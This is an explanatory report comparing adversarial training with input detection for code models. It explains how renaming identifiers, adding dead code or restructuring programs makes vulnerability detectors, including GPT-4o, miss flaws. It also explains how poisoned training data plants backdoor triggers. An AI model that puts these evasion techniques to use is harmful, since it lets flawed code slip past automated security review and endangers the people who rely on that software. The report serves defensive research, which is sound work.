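# Detecting adversarial inputs to code models, compared with adversarial training

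## What is an adversarial input to a code model, and where can it be stopped?

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input. Some code models write new programs, but this report is mostly about those that assess existing ones, for example by judging whether a program contains a security flaw. An adversarial input is a program edited to make the model answer wrongly without changing what the program does. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) describes software teams that use such models as automatic checkpoints with no human review afterwards, so a flaw that the model misses gets through.

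Defences are either proactive or reactive. Adversarial training is proactive because engineers train the model on edited programs, with the correct labels, before anyone uses it. A reactive defence leaves the model's weights unchanged and deals with each input when it arrives, for instance by flagging it as suspicious.

### Two renamed parameters

Three tasks account for most of the experiments. In defect detection, which many papers call vulnerability detection, the model predicts whether a function contains a flaw. In clone detection, it predicts whether two pieces of code are the same or similar. In code summarisation, it generates a short description of what the code does. Researchers usually test small models such as CodeBERT, which has 125 million parameters, and the similar GraphCodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5. They take a model already trained on a large body of public code and train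 it further on labelled examples of one task.

*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a seven-line C function as an example. The function reserves memory for an `FFTContext`, a structure that holds the settings for a Fourier transform, calls a second function to fill it in, frees the memory if that call fails, and returns a pointer. CodeBERT classifies the function as defective, which matches the label. Han and colleagues explain that the function may return a dangling pointer, one that refers to memory already freed. They then rename its two parameters throughout, changing `nbits` to `mp3` and `inverse` to `CPUArchState`, and CodeBERT classifies the function as not defective. Renaming the parameters doesn't change what the compiled program does, so one of the two classifications must be wrong, whether or not the label is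 correct.

CodeBERT reads code as a sequence of tokens, including names, without running it. In its training data, some names presumably appeared in flawed functions more often than other names did. A name is useful evidence as long as nobody chooses it to deceive.

Du, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, turn the idea into three conditions. Write f for the victim model (the code model under attack), x for the original code, x′ for the edited code and y for the correct answer. Then x′ is an adversarial input if:

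- f(x) = y but f(x′) ≠ y;
- x′ still obeys the syntax of its programming language;
- x′ gives the same results as x whenever the two receive the same data.

The first condition needs changing for summarisation, where many different sentences could be right. Researchers usually count an attack as successful when the model's summary no longer shares any four-word sequence with the reference summary. This test is crude because it can also count a good paraphrase as a successful attack.

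### Edits that keep the behaviour

*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense Methods for Deep Learning Models* (Pan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 rules for editing code without changing its behaviour, and *AdvCodeGen* (Jung, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 19. Most of these semantics-preserving changes are of three kinds. Renaming gives a variable, function or parameter a new name everywhere it occurs. Dead-code insertion adds lines that never run or have no effect, such as a branch whose condition is always false. Restructuring writes the same computation in another form, such as by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, changing `a > b` to `b < a`, or storing a sum in a temporary variable before the function returns it.

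Researchers more often assume that an edit preserves a program's behaviour than check that it does, because the usual datasets hold isolated functions that nobody can run. Jung and colleagues checked this on 160 C++ problems that come with unit tests. All 160 programs still passed after one edit, and between 145 and 149 passed after two, three or four successive edits. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, ran their edited versions of programs from Juliet, a suite of C test cases, and found that more than 98% of those they could execute behaved as before. So a small share of the inputs that researchers count as adversarial are programs that behave differently from the originals, and a changed answer on them may be correct.

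### How an attacker finds one

Plenty of edits leave the model's answer alone, so an attacker has to search. In the most common setting the attacker cannot see inside the victim model but can send it code and read the reply, often with a confidence score. The attack tries an edit, checks whether the model's confidence in the correct answer has dropped, keeps the edits that help, and carries on until the answer flips or the search reaches its limit. This takes a lot of queries. Four attacks recur in the tests of defences:

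- MHM, from 2020, tries new names at random and decides which to keep by Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a statistical rule for accepting or rejecting random steps.
- ALERT, from 2022, takes names that a pre-trained language model predicts for the surrounding code, and searches among them with a greedy method and a genetic algorithm.
- CODA, from 2023, borrows both structures and names from programs that carry the opposite label.
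- RNNS, also from 2023, draws its candidate names from real code and picks among them by a nearest-neighbour search over their numerical representations.

Du and colleagues found that MHM used about 1,614 queries per attacked program and ALERT about 1,946, averaged over three models and three tasks. They also found a trade-off between success and naturalness, meaning how closely code resembles what programmers normally write. MHM misled the models far more often than ALERT (57.83% of the time on average, against 20.32%), but the code it produced was less like the original. A detector can use odd names as a clue, so the attack that works best against an undefended model may not be the hardest to detect.

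### How often attacks succeed

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the victim model gives a wrong answer. Three attacks published in 2026 achieve much higher rates than older attacks in the same experiments. AdvCodeGen, by Jung and colleagues, uses a large language model to edit the code. HogVul, by Yang, He and colleagues, alternates between renaming and restructuring in a single search. Strike, by Duan and colleagues, changes the structure first and then the names. The rates below are all for defect detection. The BigVul dataset contains C and C++ functions linked to publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, and the Devign dataset contains functions from open-source projects such as FFmpeg and QEMU.

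| Attack | Dataset | Victim model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCodeGen | BigVul | StarCoder2 (3 billion parameters) | 81.51% |
| AdvCodeGen | BigVul | CodeBERT | 67.82% |
| AdvCodeGen | BigVul | GraphCodeBERT | 14.37% |
| AdvCodeGen | Devign | CodeGen2.5 | 60.25% |
| HogVul | BigVul | CodeBERT | 75.29% |
| HogVul | Devign | CodeBERT | 89.71% |
| HogVul | Devign | CodeT5 | 97.28% |
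| Strike | Juliet | CodeBERT | 98.88% |
| Strike | Juliet | CodeT5 | 97.91% |
| Strike | Juliet | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 99.96% |

These success rates shouldn't be read as a ranking, because studies test attacks and calculate success differently. When the HogVul team ran the older ALERT attack against CodeBERT on the Devign dataset, it succeeded 78.35% of the time. Jung and colleagues ran the same attack on the same model and dataset and got 22.22%. Jung's team had capped the number of search steps and removed test programs that were near-copies of others, and either choice could explain part of the gap. Studies also use different denominators. Duan and colleagues count only programs that the model first answered correctly, while the formula that Han and colleagues use divides by all altered inputs.

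Some of the victim models also performed poorly to begin with, which makes it hard to learn much about robustness from them. On Juliet, the three models in Duan and colleagues' main test answer only 64% to 65% of the yes-or-no questions correctly before any attack. Han and colleagues report that ALERT misleads two larger models, StarCoder and CodeLlama, on 86.54% and 68.74% of inputs, but those models were right only 50.14% and 48.16% of the time on clean code, about the rate expected from random guessing.

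Better evidence comes from BigVul, where Jung and colleagues' CodeBERT found 95.63% of the flaws in clean code, but AdvCodeGen still misled it on two programs in three. GraphCodeBERT looks like an exception, which Jung and colleagues attribute to the data-flow information it receives along with the text. But their GraphCodeBERT found only 39.72% of the flaws before any attack, and ALERT, which only renames, had a success rate of 52.07% against it.

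In some of these experiments, attacks succeed less often against clone detection than against defect detection. Strike's success rate, averaged over CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5, is 35.50% for clone detection and 98.54% for defect detection on Juliet. Han and colleagues report a similar gap for CodeBERT under the MHM attack, with 8.71% for clones and 36.12% for defects.

Sun and colleagues tested two large general-purpose commercial models from OpenAI, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, on 5,000 flawed C and C++ functions. On unedited code, GPT-4o recognised 46.00% of the flaws and GPT-5-mini 73.62%. They then tried five types of edit, including renaming, added comments and dead branches, none of which they had tuned to these two models. At least one of the five hid 87.00% of the flaws that GPT-4o had found and 44.04% of those that GPT-5-mini had found. GPT-4o therefore caught only about 6% of all the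 flaws under all five edits, and GPT-5-mini about 41%. Counting a success when any of five edits works is a harsher test than counting a single attack, so these rates do not belong in the table above. The newer model did much better, which is encouraging, but this is one comparison, and both models are older than the leading ones of late 2026. *ALIBI* (2026) deals with adaptive attacks that reach detectors of this type through code comments.

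### Backdoor triggers are a different problem

An attacker who can tamper with a model's training data has another way to mislead it. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) explains that the attacker adds doctored examples, realistically less than 5% of the training set, that all pair some pattern with the answer the attacker wants. The model learns the pairing and later gives that answer whenever the pattern, called a backdoor trigger, appears.

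A trigger can look identical to an adversarial edit, since dead code and renamed identifiers (names the programmer chose) are both common triggers. But a trigger exploits a weakness that the attacker put into the model, whereas an adversarial input exploits one that an honestly trained model has anyway. The same trigger also works in every program, while the attacker usually has to search for each adversarial input separately. Sun and colleagues' edits are an exception, because they insert one fixed string into many different programs, much as a trigger would, although nobody had touched GPT-4o's training data.

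Several of the detectors that researchers now try on adversarial inputs were first built to detect backdoor triggers. Pan and colleagues classify as backdoor defences the methods that blank out part of the code and watch for an abnormal jump in the model's output. These methods suit triggers because a trigger is compact, and the model should return to its normal answer without it. An adversarial edit may be spread over several names, each of which shifts the output a little, so blanking out one of them may not cause a clear jump. A defence that works against adversarial inputs may also be weaker against backdoors. One reactive defence that Han and colleagues tested on CodeBERT cut the success rate of adversarial inputs in defect detection to 9.74%, but a backdoor attack on the same task still succeeded 42.31% of the time.

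Jung and colleagues describe a scenario they call "developer reuse poisoning", in which an attacker publishes edited but still vulnerable code, hoping that automatic checks will pass it and other programmers will copy it. Despite the name, no training data changes, so the edited pieces of code are adversarial inputs in the sense used here.

### Four places to intervene

Defenses against adversarial inputs can begin as early as training. Adversarial training works at this stage, but it requires access to the model's weights, which customers of a commercial model do not have.

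The next chance to stop an adversarial input is when it arrives. A detector inspects the code, or the victim model's response to it, and either lets the input through or flags it. Somebody then has to decide whether to reject the flagged program, send it to a human reviewer or try to repair it.

The third place is repair, or purification, where a tool rewrites the suspect code, typically by replacing the names that seem to have caused the problem, and the victim model is run again on the result. The last place is the model's output, where the defence runs the model on many randomly altered copies of every input and takes a majority vote over the outputs, so it doesn't need to identify suspect inputs.

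Adversarial training for code models has received more research than input detection. Pan and colleagues list eight methods of adversarial training and six of input detection. Of those six, four concern malware and one concerns code search, which leaves only one for tasks such as defect prediction.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose an attacker edits 200 programs that the victim model had answered correctly, and the model now gets 100 of them wrong. The attack success rate is 50%. Mix those 100 adversarial inputs with 1,000 clean programs, run a detector over all of them, and the result might look like this:

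| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean inputs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, which some papers call recall, is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags by mistake, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. With the detector in place, only 10 of the attacker's original 200 programs, or 5%, still mislead the model unnoticed, but the detector also holds up 50 harmless programs.

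The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends heavily on how rare attacks are. In the table, one program in eleven is adversarial, and most flags are correct. If only one program in a thousand were adversarial, the same detector would catch 90 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 programs and raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. A detector with a 5% false positive rate could therefore be useless in a busy code repository.

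Most detectors compute a suspicion score for each input and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, so a single pair of detection and false positive rates describes a detector at only one threshold. The AUC ("area under the curve") summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Two detectors with the same AUC can still have very different detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%, which is closer to what a busy repository would need.

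## How does adversarial training protect a code model, and what does it cost?

Adversarial training builds any protection into the model's weights, so no separate system has to inspect inputs after training. The method comes from image recognition, and researchers began applying it to code around 2020.

### The objective and one round of training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the model's average error on its training examples as small as possible. Adversarial training replaces each example's error with the largest error that any allowed edit of that example could cause. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, set this out as a min-max problem. With the symbols used earlier for the victim model and its inputs, it reads:

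$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L\big(f_{\theta}(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

- θ stands for the model's weights, and f with the subscript θ is the model with those weights.
- x is a program from the training data D, y is its correct answer, and 𝔼 is the average over all such pairs.
- S(x) is the set of programs that semantics-preserving changes can turn x into.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer.

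The attacker looks for the version x′ with the highest loss (the inner maximum), and the engineer adjusts θ until even that version has a low loss (the outer minimum). If the search for x′ misses the worst edits, training doesn't directly protect the model against them.

In each round of adversarial training, the engineer takes a small batch of programs, attacks the current model with edited versions of each one, and keeps the version that produces the highest loss. Each edited program keeps the label of its original, since renaming the variables in a flawed function doesn't fix the flaw. This avoids labelling by hand, but the small share of edits that do change a program's behaviour may introduce wrong labels. The engineer then computes the loss on the edited programs, often mixed with clean ones, and updates the weights. The next batch needs a new attack, because edits that misled the model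 with its old weights may not mislead it with the new ones.

Many studies save computation by running only one round of attacks. Yin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training*, built CodeGPTSensor+, which predicts whether a person or a large language model wrote a piece of code. They first trained the model normally, then attacked it with a random 10% of the training programs. For each program, they kept the first edit that changed the model's answer or, if none did, the edit that lowered its confidence most. They then trained the model for one more pass on a mixture of 70% original and 30% adversarial programs. This is adversarial training in the broad sense, but it addresses only the weaknesses the model had before retraining.

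### Why the worst edit is hard to find

An attacker can change each pixel value in an image slightly. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to change them, so a few small steps usually produce an adversarial image. A token in code can't be changed slightly, only replaced, and most replacements for a keyword or a bracket stop the program from compiling. Han and colleagues give the example of a C function that no longer compiles after random changes to its characters, but still compiles when only the names chosen by the programmer are changed.

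Even renaming alone produces too many versions of a program to try them all. Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimate that a function with *n* parameters has roughly *Vⁿ* renamed versions, where *V* is the number of names in the vocabulary. With 5,000 names and three parameters, there are 125 billion. They also prove that finding the worst sequence of edits is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. The corresponding problem for images is NP-complete, which is generally believed to be easier. The proof relies on extremely long sequences of edits, so it has little bearing on renaming two variables, but it rules out an efficient general method unless standard beliefs about computation are wrong.

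Another difficulty is that rules for rewriting code work on its syntax tree, a diagram of how its parts fit together, while most models read a sequence of tokens. An attack inside the training loop would therefore have to call a separate program-analysis tool at every step and convert the result back to tokens.

### How the methods developed

Ramakrishnan and colleagues avoided both problems by preparing the edits before training. They applied eight kinds of edit to every program but left one name or text string blank in each, as in `if (false) { int ___ = 0; }`. During training, they used gradients to estimate the most damaging way to fill the blank. They also limited training to one edit per program, because sequences of five would have produced about 32,000 combinations.

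Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on models that read the body of a function and predict its name. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of correct words that the model predicted. On one Java dataset, the F1 of a normally trained seq2seq model fell from 32.3 to 9.8 when the attacker could make five edits. After adversarial training on single edits, it fell from 37.8 to 29.7, so the training also gave a good deal of protection against longer sequences of the same edits. Code2seq, which reads paths through the syntax tree, gained about 6 points on average under a one-edit attack, compared with 14 for seq2seq. They suspect this is because one edit alters many of these paths at once.

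In *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, however, Bielik and Vechev (2020) found that adversarial training alone brought only modest gains. Their models predicted the types of values in JavaScript and TypeScript programs, such as number or string. They counted a prediction as robust only if none of more than a thousand attempted edits produced a wrong answer. By this strict measure, five normally trained models were robust on 44.9% to 52.4% of predictions, and adversarial training added between 0.2 and 7 percentage points. They attribute these results to the length of programs, since an edit anywhere in several hundred lines can change a model's prediction.

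They made two additions. The first lets the model abstain when it is uncertain, which is easier to learn than answering every question correctly. The second removes the parts of the program that a prediction doesn't need. For example, a model can predict that `parseInt` returns a number from the function's name and its number of arguments. Once the arguments' names are removed, an attacker can't change the prediction by renaming them. When one of their models was trained this way and then required to answer every question, the share of its predictions that were robust rose from 52.1% to 67.0%, and its accuracy on clean code rose from 86.7% to 87.7%.

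When Bielik and Vechev allowed abstention, another model reached 99.98% robustness but answered only about 30% of the questions. Their definition counts an abstention as robust, so a model that never answered would score 100%. Of the predictions this model got right on clean code, 90% remained right under every edit and the rest became abstentions, which is more informative than the robustness score.

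*RoPGen* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) addresses authorship attribution, in which a model identifies who wrote a program. An attacker can hide or imitate a programmer's style, so RoPGen automatically rewrites training programs in other coding styles to make the model learn patterns that are harder to manipulate. Han and colleagues later applied the same method to defect and clone detection.

*Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension* (Li, Wu and Zhao, 2022) avoids searching through names. Before a model such as CodeBERT processes a token, it converts the token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Its method, SPACE, alters those numbers directly, so the inner search can follow gradients as it does for images. For each batch, SPACE starts with no alteration, takes several steps in the direction that raises the loss while keeping the alteration within a fixed size, and then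 updates the model's weights. To keep the altered input similar to real code, it leaves keywords unchanged and alters every occurrence of an identifier in the same way. However, the altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any real name, and an attacker can choose a name whose embedding is far from the original.

Studies disagree on whether SPACE works. Its developers report that it lowered the success rate of the ALERT attack by more than 10%, and Han and colleagues found that it reduced average attack success against CodeBERT in defect detection from 42.43% to 27.29%. But in *Mutual Learning-Based Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Code Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that attack success against CodeBERT, averaged across five datasets and three attacks, was 58.90% without SPACE and 60.23% with it. The average also rose for the other two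 models they tested. The teams calculate attack success differently, which may explain part of the disagreement, but not obviously why SPACE lowered attack success in some studies and raised it in another.

Wang and colleagues' method, MARVEL, trains two copies of a model together, one on clean code and the other on code with random noise added to the embeddings of its identifiers. The names that the model attends to most get more noise, and gradient steps then make the noise more damaging. Each copy's loss is 0.7 times its error on the true labels plus 0.3 times the difference between its output probabilities and the other copy's. Training them together is meant to make the clean copy more robust and the noisy copy more accurate. A final classifier combines the internal representations of both.

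MARVEL lowered the attack success rate in all 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. For CodeBERT the average fell from 58.90% to 30.20%.

### Attacks that were not in the training data

Yin and colleagues tested whether training a model against one attack also protects it against others. They used four attacks: ALERT, CODA, MOAA (which searches for names that mislead the model while changing as few as possible) and their own MIST, which alternates between renaming and restructuring. They split the test programs into two halves, used each attack on the first half to make a separate training set, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. They then collected edited programs from the second half that had misled the original model, so it scored 0% on them by construction, and measured how many each retrained copy got right.

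Models generally did best against the attack they had trained on. Those trained on ALERT or CODA did worse on programs edited by MOAA or MIST, while those trained on MIST had high accuracy against all four attacks. The MIST-trained versions of the models GPTSniffer and CodeGPTSensor correctly classified 99.3% and 96.1%, respectively, of Python programs edited by MOAA.

These two figures are impressive, but they are weak evidence of how well the model would resist a truly unfamiliar attack. MIST borrows its method of choosing names from MOAA, and both use a genetic algorithm that balances several goals, so training on MIST already exposes a model to edits much like MOAA's. The poor results for ALERT and CODA are also ambiguous, because most of the training examples they supplied were presumably failed attacks, and a model may learn little about any attack from those. In a separate comparison,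 those two attacks misled CodeGPTSensor on fewer than 7% of Python programs, compared with 60.15% for MIST.

A further limitation is that the edited test programs were chosen to mislead the original model. A real attacker would query the retrained model and look for edits that mislead that one. Wang and colleagues ran their attacks against the retrained models, and since MARVEL trains on noise and not on the output of any attack, all three attacks were new to it. This is the more demanding test, and the results for CodeBERT in defect detection were uneven:

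| Attack | Success rate before MARVEL | Success rate after MARVEL |
|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 58.70% | 30.01% |
| MHM | 71.11% | 69.88% |
| CODA | 97.78% | 80.17% |

Here MARVEL cut ALERT's success rate by about half but barely changed MHM's. Training with small amounts of noise around the original name may prepare a model better for ALERT's plausible names than for MHM's random ones.

Larger models can have the same problem. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on all five of their types of edit and then searched for new attacks against the fine-tuned model. Some types became less effective, but renaming attacks succeeded more often than before. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026), a study of language models more generally, similarly credits adversarial training with protection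 against the types of attack used in training. The evidence from code suggests that some of that protection extends to related attacks, but nobody can tell how much without running the new attack.

### Weights, computing time and repetition

Adversarial training requires access to the model's weights, which customers of commercial models lack, and usually to its gradients as well. Han and colleagues consider it impractical even for large open models such as StarCoder and CodeLlama. That may be too pessimistic, since Sun and colleagues did it on a model of comparable size using LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

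The search for adversarial inputs takes much of the computing time. The version of the Devign dataset that Wang and colleagues use has 21,854 training programs. At ALERT's average of about 1,946 queries per program, attacking each program once would take more than 42 million forward passes (runs of the model on one input). The full min-max objective would require a new search each time the weights changed. This explains why Yin and colleagues attacked only a tenth of their training set, and why SPACE and MARVEL work on embeddings, where a few gradient steps replace hundreds of queries. Measured training times range from under an hour for SPACE to about four days for RoPGen.

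An adversarially trained model normally runs no slower than the original, since only its weights differ. MARVEL is an exception because it runs two copies of the model on every input. Bielik and Vechev's method trains several models one after another, each on the cases that the earlier ones left unanswered, and they note that ten models take ten times as long to train as one.

A model may need more adversarial training when a new kind of attack appears. Strike, the 2026 attack by Duan and colleagues, takes its replacement names from the programs least similar to the one under attack, then gives priority to those that resemble the original name. ALERT's edits use names that suit their context, so a model trained on them has seen a different selection. Its owner would have to run Strike against the model to learn whether the old training still helps, and retrain it if not. For this reason,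 *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) proposed placing a defence in front of the finished model, so that the resource-intensive training happens only once.

### Does robustness cost accuracy on clean code?

Researchers often describe a trade-off in which a model that resists attacks becomes worse at ordinary inputs. There is a plausible reason to expect one, since adversarial training teaches the model to rely less on names, which do help it with honest code. The measurements are more mixed than this argument suggests:

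| Method | Task | Model | Clean accuracy before | After | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPGen | Defect detection | CodeBERT | 61.86% | 63.40% | Han and colleagues |
| SPACE | Defect detection | CodeBERT | 61.86% | 64.23% | Han and colleagues |
| RoPGen | Clone detection | CodeBERT | 96.72% | 97.30% | Han and colleagues |
| SPACE | Clone detection | CodeBERT | 96.72% | 97.05% | Han and colleagues |
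| SPACE | Defect detection | CodeBERT | 62.08% | 66.01% | Li and colleagues |
| MARVEL | Defect detection | CodeBERT | 64.39% | 63.18% | Wang and colleagues |
| Training on MIST | Spotting AI-written Java | CodeGPTSensor | 96.7% | 97.0% | Yin and colleagues |
| Adversarial training alone | Type prediction | GNT, a graph transformer | 89.3% | 88.3% | Bielik and Vechev |

Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy on clean inputs. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also found that F1 on clean inputs rose in seven of eight settings, by as much as 7.5 points, and fell by only 0.1 in the eighth.

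Some of the gains in the table are small enough to be partly due to chance. RoPGen's gain in defect detection was 1.54 points, and each accuracy figure for that task has a standard error of about 0.9 points if Han and colleagues used the standard Devign test set of 2,732 programs. The retrained models also had more training than the originals, which could raise accuracy on its own.

Most of the improvement on clean code seems to come from more varied training data, while the search for the most damaging edits mainly adds robustness. Training with random alterations instead of SPACE's most damaging ones still raised CodeBERT's accuracy from 62.08% to 64.57%, well over half of the full gain. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared edits that used randomly chosen names with edits that used the most damaging names. Seq2seq's F1 on clean code was almost the same with either kind of edit on all four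 datasets, but the most damaging names gave more protection under attack.

Variety helps most when a model has a lot left to learn. CodeBERT is right on about 62% of the defect-detection questions, where guessing would get about half, so anything that stops it from memorising names may help. It was already nearly perfect at classifying Java programs by the problem they solve, and MARVEL lowered its accuracy on that task from 97.06% to 95.59%. But a high starting accuracy doesn't guarantee a loss, since SPACE raised CodeBERT's accuracy on the same task to 98.51%.

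The design of the training also affects how much clean accuracy is lost. Wang and colleagues removed the second, clean copy from MARVEL and trained a single model on noisy embeddings for authorship attribution. Clean accuracy fell below that of the original models by 3 points for CodeBERT, 7 for UniXcoder and 8 for GraphCodeBERT. The test set has only 132 programs, so the drops amount to 4 to 11 programs, but all three models got worse, while none did with both copies. Mixing in ordinary examples is a simpler precaution. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) describes one version of a code-search model fine-tuned only for robustness and another that also receives batches of normal training data to preserve its search quality.

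Sun and colleagues found a clear loss, with their fine-tuned Llama model detecting fewer flaws in clean code than before. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, SPACE raised clean accuracy in ten of fifteen combinations of model and dataset, but attacks succeeded slightly more often on average, so these gains don't show that a model can become more robust without losing accuracy. MARVEL made the models harder to mislead, but it lowered clean accuracy in eight of the fifteen combinations, by at most 1.5 points.

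## How does leaving out one part of the code at a time expose an attack?

A leave-one-out detector removes or masks one part of an incoming program, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes, then repeats this for every other part. If a wrong answer depends on one planted name or line, removing that part should change the output much more than removing an ordinary part does. The detector needs only the model's outputs, whereas adversarial training changes the model's weights, so the detector can also protect a commercial model that returns a confidence score with each answer.

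### The procedure and its cost

A part can be a single token, an identifier with all its occurrences, a statement or a line. The general method has four steps:

1. Run the victim model on the whole program and record its answer and the probability of that answer.
2. Divide the program into *n* parts and make *n* copies, each with a different part removed or masked.
3. Run the model on every copy and compute a leave-one-out score for the missing part.
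4. Flag the program if the scores form a suspicious pattern, for example if the largest one exceeds a threshold.

In its simplest form, the score for part *i* is

$$s_i = f_{y^*}(x) - f_{y^*}(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here x is the whole program, x with the subscript ∖i is the copy without part *i*, y* is the model's answer on the whole program, and f with the subscript y* is the probability of that answer. The detector doesn't need the correct answer, because it only measures how much the model's own answer depends on each part.

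The detector runs *n* + 1 forward passes, one for the whole program and one for each of the *n* copies. A function with 20 identifiers takes 21 passes if the detector masks identifiers, and several hundred if it removes single tokens.

### An example with four names

The C function below fills a buffer with zeros. Its loop runs one time too many and writes one byte past the end of the buffer, so the correct answer is "defective". An attacker has renamed the parameter `size` to `mp3`. The probabilities in this example are invented.

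```c
int fill(char *buf, int mp3) {
    int i = 0;
    while (i <= mp3) buf[i++] = 0;
    return i;
}
```

Suppose the victim model now answers "not defective" with a probability of 0.90. The detector masks each of the four names in turn, everywhere it occurs:

| Masked name | Probability of "not defective" | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| `fill` | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| `buf` | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| `mp3` | 0.25 | 0.65 |
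| `i` | 0.87 | 0.03 |

Masking `mp3` reverses the model's answer, and its score is more than ten times the next highest. With a threshold of 0.30, the detector would flag the function after five forward passes and identify `mp3` as the likely cause.

### Scores that ignore the victim model

Some detectors leave out one part at a time but never look at the victim model's answer. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, developed one for backdoor triggers in English text. It uses a separate language model, GPT-2, to compute a sentence's perplexity, a number that rises as the text becomes harder to predict. The suspicion score of word *i* is

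$$s_i = p_0 - p_i$$

where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and pᵢ is its perplexity without that word. In "I really love cf this 3D movie", deleting the trigger "cf" makes the sentence much easier to predict, so "cf" gets a high score. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest of the sentence to the victim model.

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on film reviews with a backdoored BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether a review was positive. ONION removed 75.66% of the trigger words, but only 56.19% of the words it removed from sentences containing triggers were triggers. It also removed at least one word from 28.8% of clean sentences. Most of the words it removed by mistake were rare, so it may make more mistakes on code, where programmers constantly invent names.

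Researchers have since adapted ONION to code by changing the language model. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) uses CodeGPT, and *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) uses CodeLlama-7b to look for odd tokens in training data. But a better language model doesn't help if the attacker's edit looks ordinary. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) reports that ONION missed most triggers in sentences that kept their syntactic structure. ALERT's names should cause the same problem, since a language model picks them to suit the surrounding code. *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025) tested ONION on adversarial code and found that a trained detector outperformed it.

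Yefet, Alon and Yahav, in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, look for a name that doesn't fit with the others. Their victim model, code2vec, reads Java methods and predicts their names. It stores a vector for each variable name it knows, and names that occur in similar code tend to have similar vectors. The detector takes each variable in turn, averages the vectors of all the other names and literal values in the method, and measures how far the variable lies from that average:

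$$d(z) = \Big\| e(z) - \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{u \in S \setminus \{z\}} e(u) \Big\|$$

Here S is the set of all identifiers and literals in the method, e(z) is the vector of the variable z, and d(z) is its distance from the rest. The detector picks the variable with the largest distance and replaces it with a symbol for an unknown name if that distance exceeds 2.7. Computing the distances takes no forward passes, so this approach needs far less computation than the others.

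Yefet and colleagues chose the threshold on separate validation data. Lowering the threshold protects the model better but hides more harmless names, while a high enough threshold leaves the model as exposed as before. At a threshold of 2.7, the share of renaming attacks that failed rose from 6% to about 74%, and F1 on clean code fell by about 2%. The false positive rate can't be inferred from the F1 loss, because code2vec can often still predict the right answer after losing one harmless name. The test also favoured the detector, since the attack changed only one variable per program and the attacker had no access to the defence.

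### Scores based on the victim model's reaction

An unusual name may be harmless and a common one may mislead the model, so the remaining methods measure how the victim model responds when part of the code is left out.

Mosca, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, built such a detector for adversarial English text. They use the victim model's logits, the raw scores that it computes for each possible answer before converting them to probabilities. Their word-level differential reaction, or WDR, is the lead that the original answer still has over its strongest rival once word *i* is masked:

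$$WDR(x_i, f) = f(x_{\setminus i})_{y^*} - \max_{y \neq y^*} f(x_{\setminus i})_y$$

In this formula, f gives logits, and a negative value means masking the word changes the answer. With two possible answers, the lead equals the logarithm of the odds, so the invented function above has a WDR of ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.10 for `mp3` and between 1.66 and 1.99 for the other three names.

In one example, an attacker changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly" in a negative film review, which made the model classify it as positive. Masking "tough" gave a WDR of −3.64 and masking "silly" gave −2.75, so masking either word restored the correct answer. In the original review, masking "worst" lowered the lead from 6.89 to 3.43, but the answer stayed the same.

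Mosca and colleagues sort all the WDR values in a text and give the list to XGBoost, a classifier made of many small decision trees, instead of setting a threshold on the largest reaction. XGBoost learns to tell lists from adversarial texts apart from lists from clean ones. Sorting removes information about where each word stood in the text. The first three values in the list influenced the classifier most, which fits their observation that replacing two or three words is usually enough to mislead the model.

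The classifier was trained on 3,000 film reviews, half of them adversarial, with DistilBERT as the victim model. It detected 95.2% of adversarial reviews in the test set and wrongly flagged 10.5% of clean ones. A more cautious setting raised the detection rate to 98.4% and the false positive rate to 17.7%. The training data came from a single attack, but the classifier also detected between 95.5% and 97.3% of reviews altered by three other attacks, without being retrained. This is encouraging because a detector has to handle new attacks, although all four attacks work by replacing words.

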